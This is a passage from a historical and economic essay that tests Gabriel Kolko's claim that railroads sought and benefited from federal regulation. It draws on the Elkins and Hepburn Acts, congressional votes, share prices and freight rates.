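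The compromise of 1887 gave the railroads the commission they preferred, but it kept Reagan's ban on pools, the provision they had most wanted to avoid.

### The Elkins Act and its successors

The Elkins Act of 1903 is Kolko's best example. Alexander Cassatt, president of the Pennsylvania Railroad, had tried to stop giving rebates to Carnegie Steel, and Andrew Carnegie had threatened to help build a parallel line. Any large customer could put similar pressure on a railroad that feared losing its business. A law that punished all railroads and shippers for rebating would therefore save the railroads money. Cassatt's general counsel, James Logan, wrote the bill in 1901 and told reporters that it would free the railroads from "the dictation of the great shippers".

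Strub compares Logan's bill with a rival bill from a coalition of shippers. Both banned rebates, so the ban alone cannot show who had more influence. The shippers also wanted the commission to set rates for two years at a time, and Congress refused. The railroads wanted to abolish prison sentences and legalise pools. Congress abolished the prison sentences but did not legalise pools. Strub concludes that the Elkins Act supports Kolko perhaps more than any other railroad law.

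Rothbard goes further and argues that the Act in effect legalised price agreements between railroads, because it made any joint rate filed with the commission the legal rate. But a joint rate is ordinarily a single charge for a trip over connecting lines. The passage he quotes forbids a railroad to depart from a filed rate, but does not permit competitors to agree on one.

Even on the narrower reading, a railroad lawyer wrote a federal law that made railroads richer. This may not have been capture, because the law also protected small shippers, and Carpenter and Moss do not count a rule as captured merely because it suits the industry.

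Railroads were more divided over the Hepburn Act of 1906. Strub reports that 484 of the 675 business groups at hearings in 1905 wanted a stronger commission, but railroads had helped defeat an earlier bill that would have let the commission set rates. Cassatt nevertheless backed President Theodore Roosevelt's proposal. George W. Perkins, a partner of the banker J. P. Morgan, wrote to Morgan that the new law would be for the "great good of the railroads" because it dealt rebating "a death blow". Railroads also used the law as a reason to end free services, such as the New York Central's storage of flour for merchants.

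Kolko regarded the disputes over the Hepburn Act as quarrels about details. It is hard to see the power to set maximum rates as a detail, because the commission had lacked it since 1897 and shippers had demanded it for years.

In 1910 President William Howard Taft's administration proposed to legalise rate agreements, but Congress dropped the provision after railroads proposed a joint rate increase. The railroads got the Commerce Court they wanted, and it overturned the commission in 27 of its first 30 cases before Congress abolished it. The railroads influenced each law, but Congress refused in 1887, 1903 and 1910 to let them form legal pools or rate agreements, the one power Fink had thought essential.

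### Stability promised and stability delivered

The commission was friendliest to the railroads in its first years. Its chairman, Thomas Cooley, had worked as an arbitrator for Fink's pool, and another commissioner had been a railroad attorney. The *Railway Review*, a trade journal, welcomed the appointments. In June 1887 the commission gave railroads wide freedom to decide when the long-and-short-haul rule applied. Adams, by then president of the Union Pacific, said he would welcome "rigid and literal enforcement" of the whole Act.

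Aldace Walker, one of the first commissioners, wrote that intelligent railroad men already considered the commission's policy on long and short hauls "better than the pool" for preventing rate wars. This makes more sense as praise for the rule itself, which made rate wars more expensive to start, than as praise for the exemptions, as Rothbard reads it.

Early in 1889, during another rate war, Morgan called the presidents of the western railroads to New York. The commissioners met them and encouraged them to agree to maintain rates. Twenty-two railroads joined the resulting Inter-State Commerce Railway Association, which promised to report violations of the Act. Walker left the commission to chair the association. Kolko described the association as a railroad effort to interpret and enforce the Act with the commission's approval.

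The rate agreement fell apart within months. The commission could approve the agreed rates but had no power to impose them, and by the spring of 1889 rate wars had broken out again in the West. Secret rebates helped push rates down throughout the 1890s. Kolko himself titled his chapter on 1891 to 1897 "Competition and Crises: The Failure of Regulation". The commission eventually gained effective power over rates, and after 1910 it used that power to reject one increase after another.

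The executives' praise is therefore better evidence of their hopes than of their results. Some of it was also prudent, since they had nothing to gain by insulting a regulator in public. Perkins's letter to Morgan is stronger evidence because it was private, but he wrote it when the Hepburn Act passed and could only predict its effects.

Kolko claims that leading railroad men wanted federal regulation in order to control competition among themselves. Letters and testimony can support that claim, and other historians have accepted at least a modest version of it. *Railroaded*, the Spatial History Project's online notes to a history by Richard White, credits Kolko with pointing out that many railroad men favoured federal regulation that would stabilise the industry.

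Kolko also claims that the laws gave the railroads most of what they wanted. Testing this requires knowing what rates and profits would have been without the laws, which can't be learned from executives' letters. His own figures fit this claim poorly, because if rates kept falling until 1916, they fell through almost thirty years of regulation that was supposed to hold them up.

Popular versions of the thesis often fail to separate the claim that the railroads wanted regulation from the claim that they benefited from it. The economist Randall Holcombe, in a passage reprinted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day 4417* (2023), infers from the railroads' wish for stable rates that the commission turned the industry into a cartel and made it more profitable. Similarly, when an AI company asks for regulation today, its request is evidence of what it expects to gain, but the rule may work out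 differently.

### Olney's advice to Perkins

Charles Perkins, who received Richard Olney's letter, was president of the Chicago, Burlington and Quincy Railroad. The Newberry Library's *Series 3 P4*, a guide to his papers, calls him a vital force in the railroad industry as a whole. In 1892 he asked Olney to help him get rid of the commission. Olney, who had a $10,000 retainer from the Burlington, replied on December 28, about ten weeks before he became attorney general.

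Olney advised Perkins "not to destroy the Commission, but to utilize it", because it was, "or can be made, of great use to the railroads". He wrote that it satisfied the public's demand for government supervision, though the supervision was "almost entirely nominal". He also expected the commission to become more inclined to take "the business and railroad view of things" as it grew older.

The letter predicts capture over time, and the words "can be made" imply that the railroads had not yet achieved it. For the next two decades the forecast looked poor, because Congress strengthened the commission and the commission turned down rate increases.

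The exchange between Perkins and Olney fits poorly with capture at origin, the idea that the railroads wanted the law from the start. Perkins, one of the most influential railroad presidents, wanted the commission gone only five years after the Act. Olney did not say that the industry had wanted the law. He treated the commission as a concession to public opinion that had turned out to be harmless.

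The letter also describes a different benefit from the one Kolko had in mind. Olney valued the commission because it was weak and its nominal supervision could calm the public. Kolko's railroads needed a commission strong enough to keep rates up by stopping them from undercutting one another, which a nominal supervisor could not do.

One hostile railroad president does not refute Kolko's thesis. Childs reports that when the commission polled fifteen railroads, also in 1892, fourteen favoured legal pools under its control. Perkins may have been unusual, or he may have disliked the existing Act and still wanted a better one. The second explanation would change the thesis, because the railroads would then have supported a law that Congress had refused to pass, and it would remain unclear how much they wanted the Act that it did pass.

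### Why the left and the libertarians both agreed

Kolko wrote at a time when American liberals generally believed that a strong regulatory government kept capitalism in check. Jacobin's *Gabriel Kolko's Unfinished Revolution* (2014) calls his 1963 book "heresy" for that reason. The book appealed to the New Left, the radical movement of the 1960s, because it implied that reform had strengthened big business. Historians such as James Weinstein and Martin Sklar were developing a related idea, "corporate liberalism", in which leaders of large corporations accepted limited reforms to preserve their dominance.

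Libertarians liked the same history for nearly the opposite reason. Rothbard argued that if the railroads could not form a lasting cartel without the government, then the free market had been working and regulation had damaged it. Childs used Kolko's work to argue that big business itself had promoted the growth of the American state.

The two groups disagreed about what would have happened without regulation. *Capitalism at Work*, by a critic of Kolko, says he thought laissez-faire was inherently unstable, so capitalism needed the state to rescue it. Childs blamed the instability on government, which had subsidised too many railroads and encouraged a credit boom. Evidence that railroad presidents wanted protection from competition cannot show whether Kolko or Childs was right.

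Libertarians praised Kolko for nearly fifty years, but some later turned against him. Bradley and Donway reject both his theory and his history in *Gabriel Kolko's "Political Capitalism"*. *Reconsidering Gabriel Kolko*, another libertarian reappraisal, finds his evidence "surprisingly weak".

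## The case against Kolko

Kolko's critics agree that he exaggerated the railroads' part in federal regulation, but they offer conflicting alternatives to his account. Some credit merchants and oil producers, and others credit a commission that served the public. The business historian Albro Martin thought regulation had crippled the railroads. Evidence against Kolko therefore does not automatically support any one of these alternatives.

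### Merchants and oil producers

Ten years before Kolko's railroad book, Lee Benson's *Merchants, Farmers, and Railroads* (1955) gave New York City's merchants the leading role in the push for railroad regulation. The merchants had demanded the Hepburn inquiry of 1879, mostly because they thought long-haul and short-haul discrimination put them at a disadvantage against the rest of the country.

Gerald Nash, writing in 1957, instead emphasized the role of Pennsylvania's independent oil producers, who had asked for the first significant federal bill in 1876. Its sponsor, James Hopkins of Pittsburgh, had good local reasons to help them. Observatory's *Strengthening the Foundations*, a chapter of the journalist Ida Tarbell's history of Standard Oil, reports that Pittsburgh's independent oil factories had dwindled from some twenty-five to two or three in three and a half years. Another chapter,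 Observatory's *The Standard Oil Company and Politics*, blames the bill's defeat largely on two members of Congress. One headed an oil company that later belonged to the Standard Oil Trust, and the other was the father of Standard Oil's treasurer.

Kolko accepted that the producers had asked for the 1876 bill, but wrote that an attorney for the Philadelphia and Reading Railroad had apparently drafted it. In an essay for Econlib, Bradley and Donway traced this claim through Nash, whom Kolko cited, to an anonymous column in the *Chicago Daily Tribune* of January 1880, almost four years after the bill. The columnist mentioned the attorney to explain why a "Mr. Gowan" of the Reading had just supported the principles of Reagan's bill before a House committee. But Gowen (the correct spelling) was the railroad's president, and the *Philadelphia Inquirer* reported the same day that he had given Reagan's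 bill "one of the severest poundings it has yet had". Since the columnist got that week's hearing wrong, he is a poor source on who wrote the 1876 bill. The attorney may still have drafted it, but Kolko had no good evidence that he did.

Edward Purcell (1967) also traced Reagan's bill of 1878 to the oil producers' campaign, but he stressed how divided businessmen were over regulation. One reason may be that the long-and-short-haul rule could lower rates for shippers in small towns and raise them for shippers in cities, so the two groups would want opposite things from Congress.

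Kolko could use this division among shippers to defend his account. In *Railroads and Regulation, 1877–1916*, a review of Kolko's book, Harbeson (1967) notes that Kolko admitted both that the railroads had not, strictly speaking, started the movement for federal regulation and that no law could have passed without support from shippers. But Kolko argued that because shippers were divided or inarticulate, the railroads could always find enough shipper support to pass the laws they favoured.

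The 1905 hearings are a fair test of that reply, and they count against it. More than two-thirds of the business groups wanted a stronger commission. Strub reports that only the coal groups resisted, and that the railroads either owned or controlled these groups or were their main customers. When the railroads most needed allies among the shippers, they found few who did not depend on them. Congress gave the commission power over maximum rates the next year.

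### Could the law have served both sides?

In his review, whose full title includes the question "Conspiracy or Public Interest?", Harbeson argued that regulation served the public interest. Strub calls the resulting picture of the commission "sunny," but the argument is stronger than that word implies. A railroad president's praise for a ban on rebates does not show that anyone else lost by it, since the ban also protected small dealers.

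"Conspiracy" is an unfair description of Kolko's thesis, though. He wrote that political and business leaders broadly agreed about the public good, and that "no one had to be cajoled in a sinister manner". He could therefore accept that officials sincerely meant to serve the public and still ask whose idea of the public interest they had adopted.

That answer makes the thesis hard to test with a law that suited both sides. The useful tests are issues on which the railroads and their customers disagreed, such as the level of rates and the legality of pools. Congress refused to legalise pools, but this alone does not prove Harbeson right, since Hadley thought supervised pools would have served the public better than rate wars. The conflict over the level of rates reached a crisis after 1910.

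### The rate cases of 1910 to 1914

Martin's *Enterprise Denied* (1971) blamed the Hepburn and Mann-Elkins Acts for the decline of American railroads. Reason's *Back on Track* (1992), a sympathetic review of a later book by Martin, sets out the argument. Prices were beginning to rise after about thirty years without inflation, and the new laws held freight rates down while the railroads' costs went up. Earnings fell, and the rebuilding of the network, begun in 1897, stopped.

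Martin also showed how railroad men reacted to regulation, and two examples suggest that they didn't see it as a benefit their industry had sought. Expecting the Hepburn Act, Edward Harriman advised his fellow Union Pacific directors to cut planned improvements and pay much higher dividends, because otherwise "the government will take it away from us". In 1910 Fred Underwood, president of the Erie Railroad, said the railroads would do well to "go on strike against the politicians".

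In the same year the eastern railroads asked the commission for a 10 per cent increase in all freight rates. *Killing the Railroads*, Wilson Quarterly's summary of a 1997 article by Phillip Longman, describes the dispute. Louis Brandeis, the shippers' lawyer and later a Supreme Court justice, conceded that the railroads needed more money, but argued that they could save $1 million a day by adopting "scientific management", the methods of the industrial engineer Frederick Taylor. Longman considers this figure unfounded because railroad work was so different from manufacturing. The commission rejected the increase.

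The illustrative line carries 500,000 tons a year at $3 a ton and breaks even. If higher wages and coal prices raise its running cost from $1 to $1.30 a ton, it loses $150,000 a year. A 10 per cent rate increase would exactly cover the loss. Without it, the line has to save 30 cents on every ton, borrow, or put off repairs. Longman says the real railroads borrowed, which left future customers to pay for current service.

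The eastern railroads asked again in 1913, this time for a 5 per cent increase. In July 1914 the commission allowed it only in the part of their territory west of Buffalo and Pittsburgh. In December, after war had broken out in Europe, it extended the increase to most of their other traffic. The commission eventually gave way, but it did so four years after the railroads' first request and granted half as much as they had first sought.

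According to Longman, many large railroads were in desperate financial condition by the mid-1910s. The federal government took over the network in December 1917, when traffic had overwhelmed the railroads. The United States had by then been in the First World War for eight months. Reason wrongly puts the takeover on the eve of American entry, which makes regulation look like the obvious cause.

Other causes also complicate Martin's case. Reason itself attributes the end of Underwood's reconstruction of the Erie to a financial panic as well as the Mann-Elkins Act, and it criticises the antitrust suits that broke up railroad combinations. Longman gives a different account of investment. He says real rates fell steeply after 1897, with the price of moving a ton one mile down nearly 24 per cent, and that the extra traffic led railroads to spend heavily on track and cars. Regulation clearly hurt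 the railroads in these years, but how much of their collapse it caused is less clear.

Kolko could answer that Martin describes the results of regulation, not the managers' motives. An industry can ask for a regulator and then lose control of it, and railroad executives were still asking for more federal regulation from 1914 to 1916. This is a reasonable defence of his claim about what managers wanted, but he would have to give up his claim that the commission brought them stability, at least for the years after 1910.

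### Whether managers preferred Washington to the states

Kolko argued that railroad managers wanted national rules because they feared the states. William Doezema tested this claim in *Railroad Management and the Interplay of Federal and State Regulation, 1885–1916* (1976). He classified 32 years of editorials in two journals for railroad managers, the *Railroad Gazette* and the *Railway Review*, by their attitudes to state and federal regulation. He concluded that too many historians had exaggerated how radical the states were, and had assumed without good reason that managers wanted uniform national rules to replace differing state ones.

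State regulators were sometimes more lenient than federal ones. Many state commissioners accepted pools long before the ICC did and urged the ICC to support pooling. In the ICC's first year, the general manager of a South Carolina railroad cited the leniency of state regulation in the hope of softening federal regulation. Doezema also describes how the journals played the state and federal governments against each other. In 1909, for example, they opposed a proposed tax on the ground that it infringed states' rights.

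Editorials are an imperfect guide to what managers privately wanted. The *Railway Review* said in 1885 that railway papers had been working to overcome public prejudice against "the great interest they represent", so its editors were partly doing public relations. Doezema calls his figures a crude, general measure because they combine reactions to many issues. But Kolko could not easily object to this evidence, since he had relied heavily on the same kind of journal.

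Kolko's better answer to his critics is the railroads' campaign for federal control from 1914 to 1916. The railroads did prefer federal control by then, but Doezema's evidence makes it doubtful that they had preferred it all along.

### The words missing from Fink's testimony

The most damaging charge against Kolko is that he misused his sources. Much of the evidence comes from Bradley and Donway's Econlib essay, and their best example concerns Albert Fink, who managed the eastern railroads' pool. Fink testified to the House Committee on Commerce in March 1882, and the government printed his statement in *Interstate commerce*.

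Kolko introduced the testimony by saying that Fink had made specific suggestions, though he claimed to prefer a congressional investigation first. He then quoted Fink as saying that "the first step… should be to legalize" managing railroads under the pooling plan. As Kolko quotes him, Fink is telling Congress what to do next.

The three missing words, "to that end", refer back to a condition. According to Bradley and Donway, Fink had said that the government might have to act if every voluntary effort to answer the public's complaints failed. It should then help the railroads' own efforts, and the first step to that end should be to legalise pools. On the next page of the testimony, which Kolko did not quote, Fink said the government should stay out for the time being, and perhaps for good.

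The omission changed the meaning of the passage, and Kolko should not have made it. But Fink's record still supports Kolko's argument. Fink had already raised the idea of government supervision in 1876 and asked the Senate for legally enforced rates in 1879. Even Bradley and Donway accept that he hoped Congress would one day make pooling contracts enforceable in court. They consider this compatible with a free market because the contracts were voluntary. Kolko would have called it a cartel enforced by the government, so they disagree here about economics rather than about what Fink said.

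Bradley and Donway's second railroad example is Charles Francis Adams. Kolko called Adams a cynic and quoted a letter in which he told a congressman that an efficient board of commissioners could work out "whatever was necessary". Bradley and Donway point out that in the same correspondence Adams presented a somewhat stronger commission as a way to head off "a demand for extreme legislation". In his 1885 testimony to the Senate, he first recommended a "sunshine" commission like the one he had led in Massachusetts, which could only investigate, report and recommend. When the senators made clear they wanted a stronger one, he accepted minor rules such as a ban on free passes and advised them to build the commission's powers slowly.

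The full testimony makes it seem less likely that Adams was planning to capture a regulator. It does not settle the matter, because he also drafted bills to legalise pools, and a commission that started weak and learned from railroad experts might have suited the Union Pacific very well.

Bradley and Donway also found a misleading quotation in another Kolko book, *The Triumph of Conservatism*. Kolko presented Andrew Carnegie as wanting government control to deal with price competition in steel. Carnegie wrote the words in 1909, eight years after selling his steel company, and was proposing to restrain monopolies.

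Kolko's critics have also made mistakes. In *Reconsidering Gabriel Kolko*, Bradley and Donway accused him of doctoring a quotation from the railroad builder James J. Hill, but later withdrew the charge. Kolko had correctly copied the 1901 magazine version, and they had compared his text with a 1902 reprint that contained an extra word. They still maintain that his ellipsis changed Hill's meaning.

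Bradley and Donway also write from a free-market position. Bradley runs the Institute for Energy Research, where Donway works, and both regard even monopoly as legitimate if it is voluntary. That does not by itself explain their attack, since other libertarians had welcomed Kolko's work. Their position is still a reason to check the quotations, but it does not change the fact that words are missing from the Fink quotation.

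### "The gun behind the door"

Adams's retreat before the senators illustrates a wider weakness in Kolko's method. The historian Thomas McCraw used the phrase "the gun behind the door" for the coercive power that businessmen knew politicians held in reserve. Executives who feared a harsh law might propose a mild one to avoid it, even if they did not want regulation.

Suppose a railroad president expects a weak commission to cost his company $100,000 a year and Reagan's bill to cost it $400,000. He would prefer neither, but he thinks Reagan's bill might pass unless the railroads support the commission. If he puts the chance of that above one in four, the expected cost of holding out is more than $100,000 a year, and he does better to endorse the commission. His testimony would sound just like that of a president who expected to profit from the commission.

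Most of Kolko's witnesses spoke under this kind of pressure. Fink addressed the House committee on Reagan's bill in January 1880 (*Argument Before the Committee of Commerce*) and again in 1882, when the bill's ban on pools threatened the system he managed. Even his 1876 letter dates from the year Hopkins introduced the first federal bill.

The Supreme Court took away the Interstate Commerce Commission's power over rates in 1897. If railroad managers had wanted a strong commission to protect them from one another, this was the time to ask Congress to restore that power. Instead, Milton Smith of the Louisville and Nashville published an article in 1899 against "The Inordinate Demands of the Interstate Commerce Commission". In 1905, as Congress considered giving the commission power over rates, an attorney for the Michigan Central wrote an article on the limits of national regulation.

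Railroad managers behaved differently over rebates. In the same period, when the commission was weak, a railroad lawyer drafted the Elkins Act, and Doezema writes that no railroad historian disputes that most executives supported it. The contrast suggests that managers wanted the government to punish secret discounts but accepted its power over rates only when they had to.

Taken too far, McCraw's point would count every request for regulation as a concession, and then no evidence could show that an industry wanted it. The Elkins Act shows that concessions can be distinguished from regulation an industry wanted, because the railroads asked for more than the immediate threat required.

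### Regulators with aims of their own

Two newer accounts look at what reformers were trying to do. In *Escaping the Periphery*, Maggor (2024) argues that American rate regulation was a form of industrial policy. In many countries that exported raw materials, railroads made it cheaper to ship crops and minerals out and factory goods in, so the interior grew richer without developing its own industries. In his account, rate regulation controlled prices in the leading industry of the age to build up varied manufacturing in the American West.

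Strub describes how low long-distance rates from Chicago drew away grain that had once gone to Iowa markets such as Dubuque. In 1874 Iowa limited the difference between long-haul and short-haul rates. The legislators cared more about which towns would grow than about a fair return to railroad investors.

On this view, regulation deliberately moved prices away from what the market would have set. That makes it hard to describe the state laws as a service to the railroads, which bore the cost. But it may also support part of Kolko's argument, because more effective state laws would have given railroads more reason to seek relief in Washington. Maggor's account is also in tension with that of Doezema, who thinks historians have exaggerated how radical state regulation was. And it is easier to show that regulators wanted western factories than that their rates produced them.

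In *A Revisionist History of Regulatory Capture*, Novak (2014) disputes the idea that capture was discovered in the decades after the Second World War. Earlier reformers did not use the word, but they knew that private interests could corrupt public institutions, and many of their measures aimed to limit corporate influence over government. The 1887 Act, for example, barred commissioners from owning railroad stock. Novak's argument weakens any account in which reformers were too naive to see that regulation could serve the railroads. It does not show that their precautions worked, and Kolko could point out that the commission's first chairman, Thomas Cooley, had arbitrated for Fink's pool.

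### Which premises survive

Of Kolko's claims, his account of competition best withstands criticism. Martin, who disagreed with him on almost everything else, also emphasised that rates fell steadily over the last three decades of the nineteenth century. Martin took the decline as a sign of a healthy market, while Kolko thought it showed that the industry could not control itself, but neither thought that the pools had kept prices up for long.

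Kolko's premise that managers preferred federal to state control holds for the years just before the First World War but is doubtful for 1887. His belief that the Interstate Commerce Commission gave the railroads stability does not hold after 1910, when the commission refused them higher rates as their costs rose.

Railroads helped to shape each of the federal regulatory laws, but shaping a law is different from seeking it. They actively sought the Elkins Act, while in 1887 and 1906 many of them were bargaining over laws they expected to get anyway. Kolko made a stronger claim, that the railroads were "the most important single advocates of federal regulation". To prove that comparison, he would have had to study the merchants, oil producers and farmers as closely as he studied the railroad presidents, and to separate what the presidents wanted from what they conceded. The presidents' letters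 and testimony often don't show the difference, so later researchers turned to votes in Congress and railroad share prices.

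## What votes, share prices and freight rates show

Economists have tested the rival accounts of the Interstate Commerce Act against votes in Congress, share prices and freight rates. If the railroads secured the Act for their own benefit, members of Congress from districts with heavy railroad investment should have voted for it, railroad shares should have risen as its passage became likely, and freight rates should have steadied or risen afterwards. If shippers won, the opposite should have happened. A bargain between some railroads and some shippers would produce more mixed results.

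| Evidence | Railroads obtained the law | Shippers won | Some of each struck a bargain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes from railroad districts | For | Against | Against a harsh bill, for a compromise |
| Railroad shares as the law approached | Rise | Fall | Rise for some railroads |
| Shares of captive shippers | Fall | Rise | Rise |
| Rates on competitive routes | Rise or steady | No rise | Rise |
| Rates for captive shippers | Hold or rise | Fall | Fall |
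| Railroad shares when courts weakened the commission | Fall | Rise | Differ by railroad |

### How one rule could help both sides

The bargain account depends on the long-and-short-haul rule. *The Economic Incidence of the Interstate Commerce Act of 1887* (Gilligan, Marshall and Weingast, 1987) models several railroads that compete on one long route while each has a monopoly over its own short hauls. Under the rule, a railroad that takes more long-haul traffic pushes down the long-haul price and must give its captive short-haul customers the same cut. Each railroad therefore carries a little less traffic on the long route, and the price there rises without any agreement between them.

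An invented example shows that both sides can gain. Two railroads compete on a long route, and each spends $1 to carry a ton. Long-haul demand is zero at $5 a ton and grows by 100,000 tons a year for each dollar the price falls. Each railroad also has captive shippers, whose demand is also zero at $5 but grows by only 25,000 tons a year per dollar. Each railroad chooses its most profitable long-haul tonnage, taking its rival's tonnage as given.

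| For each railroad | Without the rule | With the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Long-haul price per ton | $2.33 | $2.50 |
| Captive price per ton | $3.00 | $2.50 |
| Long-haul tons | 133,333 | 125,000 |
| Captive tons | 50,000 | 62,500 |
| Earnings before fixed costs | $277,778 | $281,250 |

The captive shippers save 50 cents a ton and the railroads earn slightly more. Long-haul shippers pay for both.

The rule does not always benefit the railroads. Suppose the captive shippers would pay much more, so that the most profitable price without the rule is $5 instead of $3, still for 50,000 tons. If they ship 12,500 more tons for each dollar the price falls, the rule brings both prices to about $2.71, and each railroad's earnings fall from about $378,000 to $331,000. The railroads also lose if competition on the long route is so fierce that none of them expects its own tonnage to affect the price. The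 long-haul price then stays where it was, and the captive price falls to the same level. Gilligan and colleagues accepted that they could not tell from theory alone whether railroads gained.

### Railroad districts and the southern vote

*Regulation and the Theory of Legislative Choice* (1989), by the same three economists, explains how such a bargain could pass Congress. A bill needed a majority in both chambers. In their account, short-haul shippers dominated the House and railroads dominated the Senate, so a successful bill had to offer something to both.

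They tested this on two House votes. On July 30, 1886, the House voted 134 to 104 for Reagan's bill over a milder Senate bill from Shelby Cullom of Illinois. On January 21, 1887, it voted 219 to 41 for the compromise that became the Act. The economists tried to predict each member's vote from the value of railroad capital in his state, the return on that capital, the value of farmland, and whether his district contained a rail centre or lay north and west of Chicago.

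Poole and Rosenthal (1993), in *The Enduring Nineteenth-Century Battle for Economic Regulation*, corrected some errors in the data and reran the test. Members from states with more railroad capital and higher returns were less likely to vote for Reagan's bill, as every account except capture at origin predicts. But they were also less likely to vote for the final compromise, which railroads should have supported under the bargain account. In Connecticut and Rhode Island, where railroad returns were exceptionally high, a member's estimated chance of voting yes was below 50 percent.

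The two political scientists instead explained the votes by each member's position on a two-dimensional map, which they estimated from his whole voting record, about nine hundred votes over three terms. The first dimension ran roughly from southern Democrats to the defenders of large corporations, and the second separated farm districts from cities. They then tested how well each model classified members' votes on the choice between Reagan's bill and Cullom's. Guessing that everyone had joined the majority was right 56 per cent of the time. The economic measures were right 81 per cent of the time, the map 92 per cent, and the two together 96 per cent.

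The South was the main reason for the difference. Members from the former Confederate states backed Reagan's bill by 57 to 4, while only 5 per cent of New Englanders voted for it. Most of the debate concerned the routes between Chicago and New York, and southern routes hardly came up. Poole and Rosenthal suggest that speakers saw no need to persuade a region that was already committed. They also point out that northern investors increasingly controlled southern railroads, so the South could expect regulation to transfer money from the North as well as lower rates. The South's support does not fit well with accounts centred on railroad presidents or New York merchants.

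*Congress and Railroad Regulation* (Poole and Rosenthal, 1994) shows how much the southern coalition mattered. In December 1884 James O'Hara, a Black Republican from North Carolina, proposed to ban racial discrimination in passenger service. The House added his amendment to an earlier version of Reagan's bill, which put southern support for the whole bill at risk. No measure of railroad capital could have predicted this conflict. After two days of votes, the House voted 132 to 124 to accept "separate but equal" facilities instead, and it later passed the bill.

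The map uses votes to predict votes, which weakens it as an explanation. A simpler map built from 161 earlier votes, only four of them on railroads, did almost as well, which partly answers this objection. But a member's position on the map may itself reflect his region's economic interests, as the authors acknowledge. The comparison also favored the map because it drew on hundreds of votes for each member, while the main economic data described whole states.

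On the final House vote, neither model did much better than assuming that everyone voted yes, which would have been right for 83 per cent of members. The map classified 84 per cent correctly and the economic measures 82 per cent. In the Senate, the map did far better than the economic measures on the close votes over the long-and-short-haul rule, most of which followed party lines, but the economic measures did slightly better on final passage.

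Better data have since strengthened the case that economic interests shaped the votes. In *Voting, Regulation, and the Railroad Industry*, Henrickson and Wilson (2013) used new measures of railroad concentration and competition to study votes on the major railroad bills since 1887. They found that the amount and concentration of track in a state, competition from water transport, and farm output all strongly influenced those votes. Ideology therefore probably explains less than the 1993 comparison implied, but the claim that railroad districts supported the Act still lacks support.

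### How an event study works

A share's price reflects the profits investors expect, so news that changes those expectations should change the price immediately. An event study measures this change by estimating how a group of shares usually moves with the rest of the market, then looking for an unusual movement when the news arrives. In the 1987 study by Gilligan and colleagues, shares of the railroads between Chicago and the Atlantic typically moved about 1.7 per cent for every 1 per cent move in industrial shares. If industrial shares rose 2 per cent in a month, these railroads should have risen about 3.3 per cent. If they rose 8 per cent instead, the researcher would attribute the other 4.7 percentage points to the news.

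The study used monthly share prices from 1884 to 1888 for five groups of railroads and for an index of coal companies, which represented captive shippers. It controlled for changes in the stock market, bank clearings, iron production and the general price level. The first event was the Wabash decision of October 1886, which the economists thought made a federal law much more likely. The second was in the spring of 1887, when the commission began work and first considered how to apply the long-and-short-haul rule.

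The table shows the average unexplained monthly return, in per cent, for each two-month period. The numbers in brackets are standard errors. An estimate smaller than about twice its standard error could easily be due to chance.

| Shares | Oct–Nov 1886 | Apr–May 1887 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coal companies | 9.1 (4.7) | 6.7 (4.8) | 15.8 |
| Chicago–Atlantic railroads | 3.3 (3.1) | 7.7 (3.1) | 11.0 |
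| Southern railroads | 10.0 (3.1) | 0.1 (3.1) | 10.1 |
| Far western railroads | 1.2 (2.5) | 3.4 (2.6) | 4.6 |
| Mainly short-haul railroads | 1.5 (2.9) | 2.6 (2.9) | 4.1 |
| Iowa railroads | 0.2 (2.6) | 2.1 (2.6) | 2.3 |

All the estimates are positive, but the combined gain is statistically significant only for the coal companies, the Chicago–Atlantic railroads and the southern railroads. Taken at face value, these results support the view that a bargain helped both captive shippers and some railroads.

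Both events are hard to interpret, though. The Wabash decision freed interstate rates from state control, and railroad shares could have risen for that reason alone. Poole and Rosenthal concluded from the floor debates that Congress was going to pass some law anyway, and Kolko had thought so too. If investors also expected a law, the October gains had little to do with the federal Act. The coal companies' gain is harder to explain by the end of state control, which should not have helped captive shippers. But coal companies are an imperfect proxy for captive shippers, because railroads owned much of the hard coal.

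The second event is even more doubtful. The commission granted railroads temporary exemptions from the long-and-short-haul rule before issuing its first major ruling on it in mid-June, after the period Gilligan and colleagues measured. Investors may therefore have been welcoming leniency, rather than the strict enforcement that Gilligan and colleagues believed the commission was signalling. The same economists later found that the commission's early interpretations of the rule reversed some of the railroads' gains, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the law was valuable to them because of the rule.

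### Did investors expect a cartel?

Gilligan and colleagues also tested Kolko's account directly. If the Act's purpose was to support failing cartels, the railroads whose pools kept breaking down should have gained most. But shares in the southern railroads, which had the most successful pool of the period, rose sharply, and across the five railroad groups an unstable pool made no significant difference to share gains. Shares rose more where railroads earned more on their capital, which Gilligan and colleagues took as a sign of captive markets. They rose less where farmland was valuable and farmers presumably had more influence over state regulators.

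The test is weak because it uses only five groups of railroads to separate three influences. It also measures return on capital as gross revenue divided by investment, so a busy railroad with high expenses would look like a profitable monopoly. The theory itself does not guarantee that a railroad with richer captive markets gains more from the rule, and in the second version of the invented example such a railroad loses.

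In *Using Stock Price Data to Measure the Effects of Regulation* (1989), Robin Prager found that the Interstate Commerce Act significantly raised railroad share prices, and that court decisions in the 1890s severely restricting the Interstate Commerce Commission's powers lowered them. She read both results as support for the view that railroads welcomed regulation because it helped them enforce cartel-like agreements.

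The fall in railroad share prices when the courts weakened the commission in the 1890s is the more telling result. If the commission had mainly been a burden, prices should have risen. The end of state regulation, which complicates the 1886 result, can't explain the fall. A single railroad could gain from escaping an order while the industry lost a restraint on all its members, just as each member of a pool profited by cheating on it. That would explain why railroads fought the commission in court even though their shares fell when they won. Prager's findings are the best quantitative evidence that the railroads benefited from the commission.

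*Measuring the Effects of Regulation with Stock Price Data* (Binder, 1985) examined twenty major changes in regulation since 1887 and found that monthly and daily share prices were surprisingly poor at detecting their effects, because investors had usually anticipated the official announcements. The small and uncertain gains of the Iowa and far western railroads therefore do not show that the Act left them unaffected. A clear rise or fall can still be meaningful, but the choice of dates is critical, and a researcher who knows which way prices moved can be tempted to find an event to match.

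### Rates before and after the Act

Rates are more direct evidence of what shippers paid. Economists, including many who think the Act helped the railroads, broadly accept that short-haul rates fell after it passed. This fall counts against the simplest form of capture, in which the railroads gain at every shipper's expense.

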